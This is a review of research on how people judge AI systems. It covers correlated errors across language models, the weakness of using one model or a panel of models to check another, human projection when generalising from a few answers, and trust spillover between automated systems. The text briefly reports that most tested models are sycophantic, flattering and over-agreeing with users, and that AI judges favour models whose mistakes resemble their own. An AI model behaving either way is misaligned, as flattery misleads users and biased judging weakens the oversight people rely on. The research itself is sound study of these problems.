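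The audit covered two AI models from one developer, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers also had to assume, based on OpenAI's documentation, that the website and the API used the same trained network. Still, most published comparisons use an API, as OpenAI did when it tested the Claude models, so their results describe AI models more reliably than they describe the products built on them.

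Many AI systems seem to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too much, though the amount varies. A user who expects this of any chatbot will usually be roughly right. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 improved on ChatGPT-4o but was still sycophantic. In Anthropic's half of the 2025 joint evaluation, every AI model except o3 showed some sycophancy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

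### Mistakes that AI models share

The differences in style, refusals and setup favour a separate mental model for each system. Research on errors favours a general one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two AI models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

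After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other features, AI models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Models sold under different names can also behave almost identically. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

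More accurate AI models shared more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Any two accurate models will agree often, simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. The researchers wanted to know how far real models go beyond that. They started from an existing measure:

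κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and each model shares just over half of its mistakes with the other. Goel and colleagues' own version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. They sorted 130 AI models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

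Most of the AI models in these two papers are out of date, but the overlap persists in newer ones. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models and found an average correlation of 0.46 between their errors on a mix of standard tests. The correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same family and 0.46 for pairs from different families. On a set of harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

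Unlike the earlier example of arithmetic and quotations, Josef Chen's results showed little to gain from learning each system's strengths beyond knowing which system was best overall. On the mix of tests, the best single AI model was right 92.3% of the time, while at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7% of questions. Someone who always knew which model to ask would therefore have gained 4.4 percentage points. Chen built several programs to choose a model from the wording of the question, but they captured almost none of that gain. One was an AI model given a description of each candidate's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time.

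Multiple-choice tests probably make AI systems look more alike than they are in use. The tests require an answer, so they don't show whether a system would decline or guess, which is where systems differ most. They also offer only a few wrong answers. But systems share failures on open questions too. When Chen gave 67 AI models 330 competition mathematics problems without answer options, all 67 failed on the same 17. That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

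The table sorts the traits by how well a general model would predict them.

| Trait | Shared or system-specific? | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions it gets wrong | Partly shared, more so among accurate AI models | Many separate AI models, mostly on multiple-choice tests |
| Which wrong answer it gives | Often shared | Hundreds of separate AI models on multiple-choice tests |
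| Excessive agreement with the user | Common, but the amount varies | AI models from two developers, and two versions of ChatGPT |
| Checking a reliable partner less | Shared by the four more capable models | Six AI models in one game |
| Whom it checks after a partner's mistake | System-specific | The same six AI models |
| Word choice and length of explanation | System-specific | Five AI models from 2024 |
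| Declining or guessing when it lacks an answer | System-specific, and much affected by web search | AI models from several developers |
| Which pressure makes it abandon instructions | System-specific | Two AI models as maths tutors |

### Why similar systems are poor checkers

Shared mistakes make AI systems easier to predict, but they also make it less useful to check one system with another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of AI models that each judged whether the same claims were true. If both accept a false claim, their agreement hides the error. For two systems with the same error rate p, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

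p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose two chatbots each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and a user accepts an answer only when the two agree. If their errors are unrelated, 94% of the answers she accepts will be right. If they always make the same mistakes, only 80% will be right, the same as if she had used one chatbot.

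Choosing a system from another developer seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 AI models from five families and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. In the example of the two chatbots, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the accuracy of the accepted answers from 88% to 89%. Using more accurate chatbots would help more. If two chatbots from the same family were each right 85% of the time, 92% of the accepted answers would be right.

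The measured effect of mixing families was just as small. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. Those figures come from a method that reads each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With a second method of this kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

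Adding more systems doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

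9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong at once. The models' shared errors were not mainly due to some sentences being harder than others. On the first set, Kohli found that variation in how much people disagreed about the sentences explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall.

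An AI judge may also score systems that resemble it too highly. Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

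The more two systems' mistakes overlap, the better one mental model predicts both, but the less a user learns by asking the second to check the first. Users of today's chatbots have to learn when each one declines to answer and when it guesses, yet the chatbots' mistakes still overlap too much for agreement between them to be strong evidence that an answer is correct. Someone who wants to confirm the rent increase in a lease will usually do better to check the lease than to ask a second chatbot.

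## How do people judge what an AI can do from a few answers?

Most users never see test results for the AI systems they use. They try a system on a handful of questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Experiments show that these guesses follow consistent patterns, and that people often judge an AI system as they would judge a person who had given the same answers. Nearly all the experiments concern one system on many questions or tasks, so they show how people form a mental model before they use a second system.

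### Expectations before the first answer

People have expectations of an AI system before they see it answer anything. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to estimate how likely an AI assistant was to be right at tasks they had not yet seen it attempt. Estimates were about 8 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation, as Lee and See's review would suggest.

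What people hear about a system beforehand also affects how they judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked through three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. They first saw a page that gave the model scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, but the scores sometimes belonged to a stronger or weaker model. People's ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

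### One answer as evidence about another

A user who catches a chatbot in a mistake about chemistry may start to doubt it on biology, but probably not on television comedies. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such judgements the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f),

which is the probability a person gives to AI model f answering question x correctly, after seeing its answer to a different question x′.

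The researchers measured this function using 16,347 questions from two collections of tests for AI models. One covers 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, and the other consists of 22 tasks meant to be hard for AI. Each participant estimated the chance that an AI model would get one question right, saw its answer to another question, and then gave a new estimate for the first. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across the 79 subjects and tasks. They did not name the AI model, so participants had to rely on their ideas about AI in general.

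For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and asked mostly about those. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT distinguished them correctly 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People evidently generalise in similar enough ways for a program to learn the pattern.

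Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question seemed to matter too. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's view of whether the AI could handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

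### When a better AI model does worse

Generalising in this way can make a more capable AI model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who learns that the first is good only for arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. But a user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

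The researchers tested eight AI models for this effect. They used BERT to estimate what people would expect of each model, then scored how well those expectations matched its real answers. The score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the researchers varied the weight on each. The two count equally for a user who will give the AI any question it will probably get right. For a user who must be 99% sure, perhaps because she is asking about drug doses, doubt about a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as confidence in a right one.

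GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when both counted equally and still led for a user who required 90% certainty. At 99% certainty, it scored lowest, at 0.379 out of 1, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. This is probably because a capable model gets more of the first questions right, so people become more confident in it on every related question, including those it will get wrong.

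The reversal is small, though. At the 99% setting, almost the whole score comes from questions the AI model got wrong, so GPT-4's score implies that people would have given it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly. The equivalent for Alpaca is about 61%. Each score is based on only 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, not actual opinions about GPT-4. The calculus example shows that a better AI model can do worse when people use it, but these results are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

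### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise by assuming an AI finds the same things hard as humans do. They call this human projection.

The assumption works well for judging people. Suppose a weak pupil gets 20% of easy sums and 90% of hard problems wrong, while a strong pupil gets 2% and 60% wrong. The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to get an easy sum wrong, but only one and a half times as likely to get a hard problem wrong, so a teacher should learn much more from a mistake on an easy sum. Likewise, a correct answer to a hard problem is better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

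An AI may not fail in this pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty a person expects a task to have for an AI as a weighted average,

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI,

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for complete projection. They suggest that people project because an AI's performance is hard to predict, so they fall back on what they know about other people, and because companies design AI systems to seem human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) also points to older research in which people treated computers socially while knowing perfectly well that they were machines.

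To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people poorly predicted how well an AI would do on them. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on the ones they found easy.

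In the first experiment, 911 people each estimated ChatGPT's chances on ten problems, and another 222 estimated a random person's chances. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right but only 65% of the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones. A ten-point increase in difficulty lowered expectations by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. Part of that gap seems to come from participants thinking ChatGPT is better at mathematics than people are. Among the 10% of participants most optimistic about people, the drop for a person was about 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

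Participants then estimated the chance of success on one very hard problem, found out whether ChatGPT (or the person) had solved a different problem, and estimated again. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Difficulty mattered more after a success, possibly because participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem and an easy one seemed less relevant.

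### Does the mistake last?

A person who sees many answers might stop projecting. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 mathematics problems and asked them to assign each one to either an AI or a random human. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each type, and the best choice was humans for the easy ones and the AI for the hard ones.

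For half of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. The rest saw a "black box" with no human-like features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both types of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73% in the black-box group).

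In theory, someone who projects completely will use an AI for everything or nothing, because success on one type of problem convinces her that it is better at the other type too. Even in the Morgan group, more than half avoided that error. The error also made little difference to the number of correct answers here. Over the 20 final problems, the best split would produce about 14.4 correct answers, compared with about 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

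The improvement in people's choices depended on their knowing which problems were hard. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Many seem to have misjudged which problems humans found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

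### An absurd mistake from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey chooses from answers that people have already checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong question. Some of these failures look much sillier than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

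The researchers recruited 905 parents and expectant parents. Each read five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For one group the useless answers were understandable misreadings, and for the other they were absurd. A separate set of parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

Absurd mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen absurd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it.

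The difference in link choices is solid evidence that the type of mistake matters. The difference in later use is much less certain because it comes from about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other. The researchers also claim that absurd mistakes are no worse a sign than understandable ones, based mainly on how Dewey works. Dewey judges the similarity of texts differently from a human reader, so a mistake that looks bizarre to a parent may have been a near miss for the program.

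### A later test with a different result

The AI models in these experiments are old, and people have had more practice with AI since. Researchers still describe AI systems as "jagged", meaning good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI can be very good on average and still hard to use well if people cannot tell where its weak spots are.

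*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. The 577 participants watched the tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. It got one, three or five wrong, always among either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

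People bid less when they saw more mistakes, but the type of mistake made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Easy mistakes did lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard mistakes did. Projection may therefore have affected what participants thought without much changing what they would pay.

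Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about how clearly they can see an AI's strengths and weaknesses, and whether these match what they expected. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, although it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so either pattern of mistakes was easy to notice. Participants in the mathematics experiment, however, saw only one answer before revising their estimates. Users may judge an AI by what humans find difficult mainly when they have not yet had the chance to see the AI's own pattern of mistakes.

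### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Biswas and colleagues studied what happens when people switch tasks with the same assistant. Each of the 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with ten rounds per task. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

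People's belief in the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task predicted their belief at the start of the next. Each additional 10 points at the end of a task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, depending on the statistical method. These beliefs also affected whether participants let the assistant answer. The odds that they did rose by about a fifth for every additional 10 points of belief.

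Biswas and colleagues consider the carry-over irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. Partial pooling implies that some carry-over is rational, because someone who has just watched an assistant get most of its answers wrong has learned something about the assistant as well as about the task. She should start afresh only if she is sure that its accuracy on one task is unrelated to its accuracy on another. If she thinks that 30% of her uncertainty about its accuracy on any one task is common to everything it does, a 10-point change in her estimate for one task should change her estimate for the next by 3 points.

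The carry-over misled participants, but only because everyone met each level of accuracy once, which they had no way of knowing. Someone who started with the 90% task had two tasks left with an average accuracy of 45%, while someone who started with the 30% task had two left with an average of 75%. Higher accuracy on the first task therefore meant lower average accuracy on the rest, which is not something to expect of a real assistant.

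The 3-to-4-point figure also probably overstates how much people learned from one task about the next. Some people give high estimates for everything, so their beliefs about one task predict their beliefs about the next even if they have learned nothing. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant. This second estimate is probably too low, because it comes from only two changes of task per person, and an unusually high starting belief also tends to raise the belief at the end of the same task.

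The assistant's real accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, because it depended on the random order of the tasks and not on the participant's temperament. An extra 10 points of real accuracy raised the next starting belief by about 0.9 points, so people who had just finished the 90% task started the next one only about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just finished the 30% task. This effect is modest, and a sensible user might well show it.

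### Confident mistakes

Distrust can also spread from one type of question to another. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents a round on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. They could see the AI's stated confidence, which was normally a useful guide. One experiment mixed mathematics and trivia questions, and for a while the AI gave confident wrong answers on only one of the two subjects.

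Bets on the affected subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other subject fell by 0.53 cents, a little over half as much. As in partial pooling, people distinguished between the subjects but did not treat them as separate. It was reasonable for some of the loss of trust to spread to the other subject, because confident mistakes in mathematics are a reason to doubt the AI's confidence ratings, which participants were also using to judge its trivia answers.

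### Slow updating

Biswas and colleagues also measured how quickly people changed their minds within a task. Before the first round, they asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. They used the two replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, expressed as the number of answers that would carry the same weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, then gives the size of each later change.

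Suppose a participant expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had already seen nine answers. If the assistant's first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall by 0.70/(9 + 1), or 7 percentage points, to 63%. In the experiment, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so hers would fall to about 66.5%.

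The estimate of one half was stable across several versions of the analysis, but it depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, which many found hard to answer consistently. Fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds passed the strictest quality check. Random errors in the answers would also make people look slower than they were.

The diagram experiment suggests something similar. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the demonstration, its value to them would have fallen from 45 cents when it made one mistake in ten to 25 cents when it made five. Their average bids fell much less, from 27 cents to 21. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have had good reason not to expect the same results.

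Trust can also be slow to return. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiments, people who saw five confident mistakes early on bet an average of 5.3 cents in the last 20 of 60 rounds, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By then they had largely relearned how to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and were almost as good at it as the others (90% against 92%), but they were still reluctant to bet on it. A single confident mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets.

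### From one system to several

Participants in these experiments did not learn about two systems side by side, so applying the results to people who use several AI systems is an inference. The survey by Vafa and colleagues comes closest to measuring a mental model of AI in general, because its questions were about an unnamed AI. It measured which answers people treat as related, but not whether they would treat a mistake by ChatGPT as evidence about Gemini.

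If people update as slowly about separate systems as they do about separate tasks, they will take a long time to form a separate mental model of each one. The user in the earlier partial-pooling example should have lowered her estimate of a poor chatbot from 80% to 65%. If she updated half as much, she would lower it only to about 72% and keep treating the chatbot as fairly typical.

A user might do better to judge a new AI system by other AI systems than by people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that AI models' estimates of how hard questions would be for students agreed more with one another than with how hard the questions actually were for students. These estimates don't show which questions the models themselves can answer, but AI models also tend to get the same questions wrong. A question that one chatbot got wrong may therefore be a better warning about the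 next chatbot than a question that a person would get wrong.

Projection could also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate, but a user sees one get a simple sum wrong and the other get a difficult question about tax law wrong. If she judges them as she would judge two people, she will prefer the second chatbot, even for arithmetic.

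## When one system fails, do people lower their expectations of others?

People often lower their expectations of other systems after one fails, though usually by less than for the system that failed. Some of this spillover is rational, but it is harder to tell whether people overdo it. The longest-running research is on several automated aids inside one machine, and in most studies of separate AI systems, people react to short written stories.

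### Several aids on one panel

The earliest experiments found no spillover. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review this research in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* and report that people's trust in the two reliable subsystems did not suffer, a pattern known as component-specific trust.

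Later experiments with gauges suggested the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate, called system-wide trust, rather than judge each by its own record. The less reliable aid's mistakes therefore lowered their trust in the better one.

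With only two gauges, one faulty aid is half of the aids the operator sees. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments that reduced that share. Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one faulty one. They also dropped the flying task, which ruled out the possibility that people treated the aids as one system only because they were busy. Their faulty aid missed problems instead of raising false alarms. People still lost trust in the perfect aids under these conditions.

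Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Feedback and information about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their rates of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. This is the most troubling result of the series, because someone who knows an aid is always right can learn nothing about it from the aid on the next gauge.

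Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight. When one aid was only 70% reliable, people trusted the seven perfect ones less, and false alarms reduced that trust more than misses did. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used the same arrangement and measured whether people acted when an aid reported a problem and whether they left the gauge alone when it reported nothing. False alarms from the one bad aid reduced both kinds of dependence on the good aids more than misses did, probably because a false alarm interrupts the operator, who looks at the gauge and finds nothing wrong, while a miss may go unnoticed.

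If people held a single estimate for the whole panel, one bad aid should lower it less when there are more gauges. An aid that is 70% reliable would bring the estimate down to 85% when paired with one perfect aid, but only to about 96% when grouped with seven. Measurable spillover across eight gauges may therefore mean that people gave the bad aid more than an eighth of the weight in their overall impression.

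Some results that researchers call system-wide trust don't show people treating a panel as one unit. Lopez and colleagues apply the term to any spillover, and they describe a "pull down" effect in which the reliable aids lose some trust but less than the faulty one. Partial pooling would produce the same pattern. In one experiment they review, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on each component's performance. With this feedback, people no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the others.

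According to Lopez and colleagues, the spillover can make people slower and less accurate when they work with reliable aids, and lead them to check those aids more often. But it is sometimes useful. If a processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works, the operator should stop using all of them as soon as one becomes unreliable.

### Oxygen masks and landing gear

Unlike the operators in the gauge experiments, airline passengers can't see how each device performs. Several researchers have used vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary situation, to study what passengers conclude when one device on a plane fails.

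In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen. A control group read about a flight on which the masks stayed in place. Trust in all five devices was lower after the failure, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

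Rice and colleagues found the effect again with 94 Americans, using the same story. They also found it with 120 people who read about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Those participants rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Both stories involve false alarms, which caused more spillover than misses did in the gauge experiments.

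The researchers tested whether a dozen or so characteristics, including age, income, education and fear of flying, predicted who lost trust in the devices that had not failed. The only one that helped predict this was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the airline study and 18% in the car study. This is nearly another measure of the same reaction, and participants answered the question just after reading about a failure. The analyses also covered only about 50 and 60 people, too few to rule out the other characteristics.

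Distrust of a device can also spread to people. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in India and the United States, and also asked about their trust in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and airline's chief executive. Trust in the people fell as well as trust in the devices, even though the chief executive plays no part in flying the plane. The effect remained when the researchers left the masks out of the analysis.

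Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, tested with 400 people whether a loss of trust spreads in the opposite direction, from humans to automation. Some participants read about a flight in which the plane descended unexpectedly and the pilot admitted to an error. They trusted the aircraft's automated devices less than participants who read about an uneventful flight.

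Emotion may be part of the explanation. Mehta and Rice asked participants how the scenario made them feel. Among the Indian participants, the statistical link between the failure and trust in the other devices fell by about half, from −0.35 to −0.18, once the analysis controlled for those feelings. But the feelings and the trust ratings came from the same questionnaire, so distrust could have caused the bad feelings rather than the reverse.

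A passenger has good reason to generalise, because the same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear and hires the pilot. If the masks fall for no reason, the maintenance may be poor in general. Losing almost as much trust in the landing gear as in the masks is harder to justify, but the ratings don't measure how likely people thought a failure was. People rated their trust from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust), and someone could lower their rating of the landing gear from 2 to 0 while remaining almost certain that it would work.

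### Operators who told the systems apart

In at least one experiment, a faulty drone increased experienced operators' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other drones. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested 13 current and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones in each, and in four of the scenarios one drone made errors. The pilots had to report unusual behaviour and choose a drone to strike a ground target.

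Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons called for replication. The result may reflect the pilots' expertise, as the researchers suggest, but the task could also explain it. The pilots watched every drone and then had to pick one, so they had evidence and a reason to tell the drones apart, both of which the airline passengers in the vignettes lacked.

*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports support for system-wide trust in robot swarms. Unlike separate AI systems, though, a swarm works as a unit and may do its job worse when some of its robots fail, so people have good reason to judge it as a whole.

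A failure in one component can also change people's trust in the others without changing how much they use them. Lopez and colleagues had students use a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms, by hand or by automation. The automation worked perfectly until its reliability in one room fell to 60%. When a single voice assistant ran all four rooms, students' trust changed for every room, but they used the automation less only in the room where it had become unreliable. Measuring only trust or only use would therefore have led to different conclusions about whether the failure affected the other rooms.

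The difference matters for people who use several chatbots. Someone may say that a mistake by ChatGPT has lowered her confidence in AI but keep using Gemini as before.

### An algorithm's failure as evidence about other algorithms

The components in these experiments belonged to one aircraft, house or control panel. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied separate systems. They asked whether people generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. They ran 13 studies with a total of 3,724 participants, and preregistered them all, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

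In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell suddenly from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

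The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative American sample, which read about errors in social security payments, and in a sample of people with a background in computing or high technology. Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference. It was about 0.35 standard deviations in these three studies, which is small to moderate by psychology's usual standards.

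Every participant read about a failure, so the studies don't show how far anyone's expectations fell. People may have rated Kentucky's algorithm at 5.32 partly because they already thought badly of such algorithms. In some later studies, the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong. This gave both groups the same overall error rate, but people could still believe that algorithms were wrong more often than that and human officials less often.

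### Why algorithms may seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by social categorisation. Psychologists have long found that people divide others into groups they belong to and groups they don't, and see members of the other groups as more alike. The researchers argue that people treat algorithms as a group they don't belong to. If people see all algorithms as alike, they will take one algorithm's failure as strong evidence about the next. When the researchers asked 300 people to rate how far various algorithms and human officials belonged to the same group as they did, algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and humans 5.34.

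A study with 502 people measured this belief directly. Participants rated the similarity among algorithms that do such work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people who do it. They also rated another algorithm 0.67 points more likely to fail than another person. The difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of those points. People who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed the same gap as everyone else.

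Participants in that study rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their prediction. Another experiment, with 403 people, avoided this problem by changing what people believed beforehand. The researchers told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Those participants rated the second algorithm's likelihood of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who read the same story without that information. The rating for a second person was 4.45, and the difference between 4.64 and 4.45 was not statistically significant.

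That 0.64-point drop is the best evidence in the paper that people were learning about one algorithm from another. Both groups read about the same failure and judged the same kind of system, and only the description of how much algorithms differ changed. If participants had just disliked algorithms, the description should have made little difference. They also reacted roughly as they should under partial pooling when systems differ a lot.

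The gap was smaller among people who felt comfortable with new technology, and was statistically significant only for those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort. The average participant scored 3.41. The gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with help from the second algorithm. Participants rated the likelihood of a wrong decision at 4.30 in that case, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone and 4.60 for a person.

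Longoni and colleagues take this to mean that human oversight prevents spillover. But with oversight, people are judging the algorithm and the official together. Participants may have been just as sure that the second algorithm would make mistakes, but expected the official to catch them.

### From expectations to behaviour

Lower expectations could lead people to avoid services they need. Longoni and colleagues also studied this, with 201 people who were expecting a child or had one under 18. Participants read about errors in a state programme that supports poor families, then rated how likely they would be to apply to such a programme in their own state if they needed it. On average, they said they would be less likely to apply when an algorithm calculated the benefits (3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely) than when a person did (2.93).

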